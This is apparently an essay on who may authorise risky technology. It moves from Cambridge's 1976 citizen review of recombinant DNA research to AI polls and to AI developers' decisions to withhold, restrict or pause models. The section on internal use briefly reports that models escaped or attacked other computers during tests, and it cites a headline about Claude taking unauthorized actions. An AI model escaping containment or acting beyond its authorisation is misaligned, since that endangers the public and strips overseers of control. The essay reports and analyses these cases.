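The research used recombinant DNA, which biologists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. They often put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so critics feared that an altered strain could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 many molecular biologists backed a voluntary delay of the most worrying experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on precautions.

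According to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the meeting discussed how the research should proceed, not whether it should. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, then issued guidelines based largely on the discussions. The guidelines ranked laboratories by how well they contained organisms, from P1, the least secure, to P4. A committee of mainly biomedical researchers had drafted the guidelines, which gave a laboratory's neighbours no say. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had argued in an open letter to the meeting that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation".

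The scientists had raised the alarm about their own work before anyone was hurt, which few industries have done. But much like an AI developer that writes its own safety framework, they knew the most about the danger and also wanted the work to continue. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal support, so private companies could ignore them.

### Why Cambridge turned to its residents

Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge. In February 1976 it placed a classified newspaper notice announcing a public meeting about the building work. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed the laboratory and invited a city councillor to hear the university's internal debate. In June a weekly newspaper put the story on its cover, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called hearings.

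Councillors asked the scientists whether there was zero risk. According to Cambridge Day (2026), the audience reacted badly when the scientists answered in probabilities. On July 7 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Scheffler, however, describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work. The council also voted to create the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

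A letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) to its council explains how the city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board's members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the first two groups would spend their time trying to win over the third. He also rejected a board of scientists. The dispute had begun among scientists, so he thought knowledgeable ones without preconceived views would be extremely hard to find, and some people had complained about researchers with a personal interest controlling the research.

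Sullivan instead appointed nine residents, though some later accounts give the number as seven or eight. They included a former mayor, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse and a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital. None had done biological research. But they were not all neutral. Scheffler describes one member, the academic Sheldon Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People.

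### What the board heard and recommended

The board met twice a week for four months. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, members ran their proceedings like a jury and cross-examined experts for and against the research. They could request laboratory plans and reports from the universities' safety committees and, with the city manager's approval, hire their own scientific consultants. Their task was only to judge whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, and they left aside what they called the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering.

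The board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. Scheffler writes that it had set out to require proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". Yet The Economist's *One city's concern* reported its conclusion that neither the risks nor the benefits of the experiments were properly known. Under its original standard, the board would have had to refuse permission because the risks were unknown. Instead, the members added precautions until they were willing to accept the remaining risk.

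The most important precaution required P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside the laboratory. In *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton quotes Daniel Hayes, the board's chairman, as explaining that this added a safeguard "at not much trouble to the researcher". British nuclear regulators reason similarly when they require operators to reduce a risk as far as reasonably practicable.

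Dalton also found people on both sides who praised the board. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said it had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed, but thought the rules for P3 laboratories were strict enough for P4 experiments. Approval from both men is good evidence that people without scientific training can follow a technical dispute, but it does not prove that the board judged the danger correctly. Nobody has linked a public health crisis to recombinant DNA since, which could mean that the precautions worked or that they were never needed.

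### What the city enacted

The board could only advise. On February 7, 1977, the elected council turned its advice into law by nine votes to none. Vellucci had wanted a ban, but The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that even he voted in favour.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, including companies. It banned the experiments the NIH considered most dangerous. Universities had to investigate unusual illnesses among laboratory workers and put a community representative on their safety committees. The ordinance created a city committee to review every proposal and visit laboratories. The city could fine violators $200 a day, and its health commissioner could close their laboratories.

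Cambridge adopted the scientists' rules, but if the NIH later decided that an experiment needed less containment, researchers in the city still needed the city committee's approval.

By The Economist's count, the board's work delayed research by seven months. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the ordinance forbade experiments he wanted to do that were "legal by NIH" standards. Harvard's biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere until their own was ready.

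The city also neglected its new system. In 1978 it repealed the rules by accident, and by 1979 the oversight committee had lost too many members to function. The biotechnology company Biogen prompted the city to revive the system when it wanted to open a laboratory there in 1980. Its managers preferred Cambridge's strict rules to the uncertainty in neighbouring towns, where residents were only beginning to argue about the research. In one year, Somerville's aldermen refused another company a permit and residents of a Boston neighbourhood packed a hearing on that company's plans. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in Cambridge. Clear rules may have helped to attract them, but so did Harvard and MIT, and a town without famous universities might have driven the companies away with the same rules.

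### What AI developers have asked the public

AI developers have consulted the public about how their models should behave. In 2023, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the most widely supported principles and compared it with one trained on principles the company had written. The exercise covered matters such as whether a chatbot should give balanced information, but the organizers did not ask participants what chance of catastrophe Anthropic may accept. Anthropic also did not promise to use the results in its products.

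The same year, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 through its Democratic Inputs to AI program for experiments in democratically setting rules for AI systems. It said at the start that the results would not be binding. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries and changed parts of the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Also in 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a forum with companies including Cohere and Meta, in which people in the United States and India would discuss AI agents. The two 2025 exercises concerned how AI should behave rather than catastrophic risk, and the companies could reject the participants' views.

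These consultations can improve a product, but they cover the decisions that are easiest to escape, since a customer who dislikes how one chatbot behaves can use another. But the safety frameworks that researchers scored in 2025 showed almost no consultation on the level of risk.

Unlike these exercises, the Cambridge board considered whether research should go ahead, could seek evidence that the universities had not published, and reported to a council that could close a laboratory. An AI panel with similar powers would need to see unpublished material, such as what Anthropic redacts from its public Risk Reports. The panel's members could sign confidentiality agreements, as outside evaluators do.

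### What the polls measure

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 US adults, taken from September 29 to October 5, 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The pollsters first described "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled humans across many tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. They told respondents that supporters expected great benefits and critics warned of serious risks.

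The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of respondents thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or wait until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent wanted it developed as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, but the question also offered permissive options.

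The phrase "proven safe" leaves out the hardest part of the decision, which is how low the risk must be. Someone who would accept any yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 would choose the same answer as someone who would insist on 1 in a billion. The poll also asked people to rate the likelihood of various outcomes from 0 to 100, and half thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. These ratings are estimates of how likely harm is, and a legislature could not use them to determine how much risk the public would accept.

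When asked "who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI", respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, followed by national regulators and independent scientific organisations. AI companies came fourth. The institute also cites an April 2025 Pew study in which 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Developers therefore seem to lack sociological legitimacy as well as public authorisation. But no electorate controls international scientific organisations either, though respondents chose them most often.

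### How wording changes the answer

People often approve several policies when pollsters ask about each one separately. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development. Regulating AI like software was also among the three most popular approaches, ahead of an immediate pause at 64 percent, so at least 64 percent supported it. Since 73 + 64 = 137, at least 37 percent of respondents supported both policies, and campaigners on either side could quote their answers.

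Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults between October 7 and 16, 2025, just after the other poll ended. They described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and apps that recommend films, then asked how far people agreed with these statements:

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Regardless of the potential benefits, it is wrong to create artificial intelligence" | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
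| "Humanity should not have the power to create artificial intelligence" | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| "Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of artificial intelligence" | 26.7% | 29.6% | 43.8% |
| "Given the potential benefits, it would be irresponsible to not create artificial intelligence" | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |

The last two statements express similar ideas, but support for the last is nine points higher. Even more oddly, about 27 percent told Eom and colleagues that creating AI of any kind was wrong, while only 17 percent in the Bryson Gillette poll said companies should never develop expert-level AI, which is much more powerful. The most likely reason is that people in the Bryson Gillette poll could also answer that companies should wait until the technology was safe.

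Eom and colleagues also found that 48.6 percent considered AI mostly or very risky for society, but only 24.1 percent considered it that risky for themselves. A legislature might therefore get a more permissive answer if it asked people what risk they would accept than if it asked what risk the country should accept.

Polls from 2026 have similar limits. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favoured pausing AI development and data center construction to put safeguards in place. Someone could support that pause only because they dislike the data center planned for their town. Austin also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That question at least mentions a drawback,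 but it does not specify whether the delay would last a month or a decade.

Austin concludes that most people would reject Sam Altman's view that the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits. The figures do not establish this. A person can support strict safety standards for cars and still accept some road deaths.

### A survey that asked for a threshold

One survey did ask people to compare the risk with a limit of their own, but it polled national security professionals, not the public. The Institute for Security and Technology published it as *Safety Takes a Back Seat* on September 2, 2026. Respondents included former under secretaries in the US government and retired generals and admirals, and the survey received funding from the Future of Life Institute. The survey defined a catastrophe as an event caused by AI that kills at least 10 million people, and 40 percent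 of respondents put the chance of one by 2050 at 5 percent or more.

Sixty-one percent put the probability of catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. This design separates respondents' estimates of the risk from their views on how much risk is acceptable. If two retired generals both estimated the risk at 5 percent, but one would tolerate 2 percent and the other 10 percent, only the first would count towards the 61 percent, and readers would know that the two disagree about values rather than facts.

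A 5 percent chance spread evenly over the 24 years to 2050 is about 1 in 470 a year, more than ten times Britain's limit for major industrial accidents.

A survey of the general public could copy the design, but it should measure how much risk people would accept for other benefits as well as for national leadership. People who care little about beating China might accept some risk for a cancer cure, and others might accept no risk for either goal.

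Respondents would still find small probabilities hard to judge. A yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 adds up to about 1 percent over 50 years. A respondent might accept the first figure and reject the second, although both describe the same risk. Pollsters could show both figures, or compare the risk with familiar ones, but their choice of comparison would influence the answer.

### What a panel adds to a poll

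A panel has time to notice such things. The Cambridge members had months to question witnesses, while someone who answers a pollster in a minute cannot ask what "proven safe" means. The members also never had to name a probability, because they compared the proposed laboratory with a version that had more safeguards. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1980 that people judge risk by choosing between whole options. If that is right, the comparison suited the panel. An AI panel could similarly choose between releasing a model now with filters that stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and waiting six months for filters that stop 99.9 percent. Regulators could then work out the level of risk implied by the panel's choices.

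But nine people cannot reliably represent a city, even if officials choose them by lot. If a third of residents oppose a project, the chance that opponents form a majority on a random panel of nine is about one in seven. On a panel of 99, the chance is well below 1 in 1,000. Sullivan picked the Cambridge members himself, so the outcome also depended on his judgment and honesty. A developer that picked its own panel would have a stronger reason to choose unrepresentative members.

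Whoever writes the panel's question has influence too. Cambridge asked its board about public health within the city, so the board did not answer people who thought the research was wrong in itself or feared what companies would later do with it. Similarly, a panel that was asked only how an AI developer should release its next model could not conclude that the developer should stop training new ones.

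These faults are reasons to let an independent body choose the members and to let the members widen the question. They are also reasons to leave the final decision to elected representatives, as Cambridge did, because voters could remove a councillor who followed bad advice but not the board's members.

### Whether one public can consent for others

Before the hearings, the chairman of Harvard's safety committee, Daniel Branton, wondered why people were talking only about Cambridge. If an organism escaped, he said, "we might as well be talking about the world". He meant to play down the city's special concern, but his remark also shows the limit of the council's authority. It could accept a risk for Cambridge residents, but had no right to accept one for anyone outside the city.

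A community that refuses a risk may also move it elsewhere. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and founder of Biogen, feared that the Cambridge rules would delay his work. He did important experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare research centre, near people who had not voted on Cambridge's ordinance.

The EU's AI Office faces the same limit when it allows a risky AI model, and American voters would too. A panel of 100 people drawn at random from the whole world would include about four Americans and 18 Indians. It could show whether people in poorer countries, who may need new medicines more and have less protection against a pandemic, would weigh the benefits and risks differently. But no world legislature exists to adopt its advice. The nearest substitute is probably an agreement among many governments. It would carry more authority if each government had consulted its citizens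 first, though citizens of dictatorships would still have no real say.

Nobody can consult people who have not been born. An elderly patient might reasonably accept a large risk of catastrophe for the chance of a cure, but a child, who cannot vote, has many more years to lose. Later generations would lose even more if everyone died, and they can never vote today's politicians out.

Future people cannot have a veto over every risk, though. Each generation builds dams, borrows money and develops medicines without their consent, and they often benefit. Refusing AI could also leave them without cures. But a later generation can drain a dam that turns out to be dangerous, while nobody could undo extinction or a permanent loss of control. A public therefore has a much stronger claim to accept a risk on behalf of its grandchildren if they will still be able to decide differently.

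Some governments appoint an official to speak for people not yet born. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies but cannot veto their decisions. A similar official could question a proposed limit on AI risk before a legislature adopted it, and could require ministers to explain why they thought people born in 2100 would have agreed to it.

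## Withholding a model: does the same objection apply to private caution?

A company that releases a dangerous model exposes strangers to a risk they did not authorise it to impose, but withholding the model also affects strangers without their authorisation. For example, a hospital might have used the model to find flaws in its computers before criminals did. Critics can therefore object that the public never authorised the company to refuse such a benefit on everyone's behalf.

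### Choosing who may use a model

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs of English. The company feared that people would use it for fake news and spam, so at first it published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young researchers had published their own copy. Some critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to attract attention.

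The stakes were higher when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because the model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. The recipients included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic chose them itself, and the organisations it left out had no legal right to appeal.

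Giving only a few organizations access to a model can still protect many people outside them. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update is safer. But if a hospital wrote its own appointment system, none of the organizations with access would be checking it. Anthropic also left out most foreign governments, although Britain's AI Security Institute could test the model.

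Wider access followed within about two months. By June 12 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department then temporarily forced it off the market. Open models soon catch up with closed ones at hacking, so restricting access can give defenders a head start but not lasting protection.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic did sell its models to the US Defense Department, but its contracts prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports what followed. On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that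 using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Officials argued that elected leaders must decide how the country fights. Trump wrote that this decision belonged to the commander-in-chief, not a company, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. The government also argued that the restrictions were dangerous because a model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

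Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked two broader orders. In one, Trump had banned Anthropic across the federal government, and in the other, Hegseth had forbidden military contractors to do business with the company.

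On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the department keep removing Claude.

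On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. On November 20, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree.

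A government may refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes. This one also had alternatives, since OpenAI agreed to supply the department as soon as the talks with Anthropic failed. Elected officials could therefore still decide how the United States fights, though without Anthropic's help on two kinds of work. Barring contractors from all business with Anthropic went much further than refusing to buy, since a firm that builds radar for the military could not have used Claude to run its payroll.

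The officials had a better argument about control after the sale. A supplier that can change a model soldiers already depend on has more power over them than one that declined to sell. Clear terms, advance notice and a second supplier would each reduce that power.

### The delay announced on November 30

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that criminals could not easily misuse them, according to AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

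Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in earlier months.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is delayed. On this estimate, Anthropic must wait 14 to 21 days for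 each day it delays dangerous capabilities.

The 14-day wait could matter more. The group's median estimate is that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the estimated delays are about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work.

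### Why a refusal might need permission

Withholding a model can cost lives. Suppose a finished model would speed up medical research enough to save 200 lives a year. A six-week delay would then cost

200 × 6/52 ≈ 23 lives.

Those patients had no say in the delay, and the company weighed their lives against a danger it had estimated itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". He adds that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

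Altman's objection is about power. Some people think AI is so dangerous that a single laboratory should hold it and share out the gains. Altman said he understood that view but called that arrangement "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*). *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes his warning that severe limits on access would leave people "shut out of the kind of power and benefits and control" they should have. Altman's company sells access, so he has a financial interest in this view. He also thinks the world should not accept catastrophic risks, so his objection leaves room for withholding some models.

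A developer that gives a model only to selected customers also helps them against their competitors. If one bank can repair its systems in April and another has to wait until June, thieves will concentrate on the second bank, and its customers may leave.

On this view, releasing a model and withholding it are both decisions about other people's lives, and an unelected company has no more right to make one than the other.

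### Why refusing is usually different

Failing to help people is usually less serious than endangering them. Hansson's right protects people from risks that others impose on them, but does not entitle anyone to a product. For example, a patient can demand that a laboratory not release a virus into the street, but not that it develop a particular drug.

Aviation has a similar asymmetry. Under American rules, a captain may refuse to take off in an aircraft that the FAA has certified and the airline wants to fly. The passengers did not elect the captain, and some may miss a wedding or a hospital appointment, yet few people would say the captain needs their consent to stay on the ground. But the captain may not take off in an aircraft the FAA has grounded, even if every passenger agrees.

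A company can also reverse a decision to withhold a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 after nine months, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded or undo a pandemic. Delay can do irreversible harm too, such as the deaths of the 23 patients in the example. That harm grows week by week, though, and the company can stop it from growing by releasing the model, whereas an extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

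A lone refusal also leaves everyone else free to act. Researchers copied GPT-2, the Pentagon turned to OpenAI, and Anthropic's competitors can keep training while it waits. Anthropic has used this point to argue against pausing alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes second-hand a company statement that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. If that is right, a company that pauses alone exercises little power over anyone else. Critics cannot consistently object both that such a pause is futile because rivals will carry on and that it takes a decision away from the public.

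### Where the difference disappears

A model may still be dangerous if a company uses it internally without selling it. The November pause covers general release, so apart from the 14-day wait, Anthropic can keep using new models in its own research. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) said of earlier pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither is stopping". A model in internal use can escape or attack other people's computers, as models from both companies have done during tests.

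When a company withholds a powerful model but uses it internally, the public bears the risk of that use without getting the product, and outside researchers have less chance to discover what is wrong with the model. The company meanwhile gets research help that its competitors lack. Internal use therefore needs the same justification as release, even if the company describes its decision as caution.

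The difference also shrinks when a company is the only supplier. Suppose one manufacturer has the only vaccine in a pandemic and refuses to sell it. Nobody can get a vaccine from anyone else, so the refusal determines who lives. Many governments can respond with a compulsory licence, which lets another manufacturer make the product without the patent holder's consent. AI developers seldom have a long lead, but even a short one can matter. In April, an organisation with a flaw that only Mythos Preview could find had no alternative supplier.

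Selective access raises the objection even when nobody has a monopoly. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, it decided whose software to make safe first. Governments usually make that kind of decision, for example when they ration vaccines or choose which towns get flood defences. If Anthropic had kept the model from everyone, it would not have protected one bank ahead of another.

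Anthropic had a sensible reason to give the model first to companies whose software millions of people use, and giving it to nobody would probably have protected fewer people. But two of the companies it chose, Amazon and Google, were also among its largest investors. That is a reason for someone without a stake in Anthropic to check the choice, though it does not prove favouritism, since both companies would belong on almost any list of important software makers.

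### Whether a government may order a company to take risks

In September, Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown. On September 14 he called warnings that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Austin reports that he also threatened frontier developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI down.

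Trump may not have meant to punish caution. *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system* (Ma, 2026) reports that on September 19 he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and pointed to the existing justice system. He may have meant that prosecutors could deal with companies whose AI did harm. But a company considering a pause could reasonably have taken his words as a threat.

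Austin points out that the government could also use antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating several developers, and one of its officials said of the AI race, "We need to win". An antitrust case could stop developers from agreeing to slow down, but it would be hard to bring one against a company that delayed its own training run without consulting anyone, as Anthropic says it did in November.

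Governments sometimes compel companies to supply things. The Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, lets the president make American companies put defence orders ahead of other orders. But requiring a company to deliver its existing product sooner is different from requiring it to create a new danger.

If the president ordered Anthropic to start its delayed training run without the security improvements it was waiting for, the government would be imposing the risk on the public. It would need a law authorizing the order, competent advice and published reasons, and people would need a chance to object before the training began. An election gives a president a better claim to make this decision than a chief executive has, but not a right to accept the risk for people in other countries.

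A public limit on risk is normally a maximum, so a company that takes less risk than the limit allows is not defying the legislature that set it. An FAA certificate, for example, permits an airline to fly an aircraft but does not require it to, and a nuclear operator may shut down a reactor that its licence would let it run.

The case for compulsion is stronger in an emergency. If a foreign state were attacking hospitals and one company's model were the only effective defence, the government might be justified in taking control of the model. The government should then run it under its own authority and answer for the results, much as it does when it issues a compulsory licence.

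Punishing caution would also encourage companies to hide their doubts, as Viscusi thinks jury verdicts did in the car industry. An AI developer that expected a penalty for slowing down would have a reason not to record that its next model might be unsafe.

### Which tests apply to withholding

A company that keeps a model from everyone, including its own researchers, normally needs no public authorisation. It does need some if it is the only supplier or if it chooses whom to protect. Risky internal use requires as much authorisation as a release. For a model like Mythos Preview, a public agency could choose the first recipients, or approve the criteria for choosing them if there were no time to review each one.

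The competence test matters less for withholding a model than for releasing one, because a company that wrongly judges a model dangerous can release it later. But misjudging the effect of a pause can also do harm. If legislators believe that a six-week delay gives them six more weeks to prepare, and forecasters are right that it gives them two or three days, they may act too late.

The interest test applies almost in full, because caution can be profitable. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, although other news may have contributed. A restricted model can seem more impressive, and a company that keeps its best model for its own research may pull ahead of its rivals. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that he was not worried enough to delay the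 company's stock market listing.

A company should explain any refusal that affects many people, because otherwise they cannot tell caution from marketing or favouritism. Amodei explained the November delay in an essay of more than 4,000 words, but Anthropic alone will judge in January whether it has made enough progress to start training.

People who are refused access to a model have little need to appeal if they can buy a similar one elsewhere. But an organisation left off an access list like the one for Mythos Preview needs a quick appeal, because criminals could attack it within days.

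The public has more need to contest the end of a pause. Anthropic can resume training without anyone's permission, and the people who would bear the risk cannot stop it. After earlier pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Lifland expects officials to face disputed judgment calls if they gain the power to block models, but still prefers that to "trusting the companies to accurately weigh the risks and benefits" of their own work.
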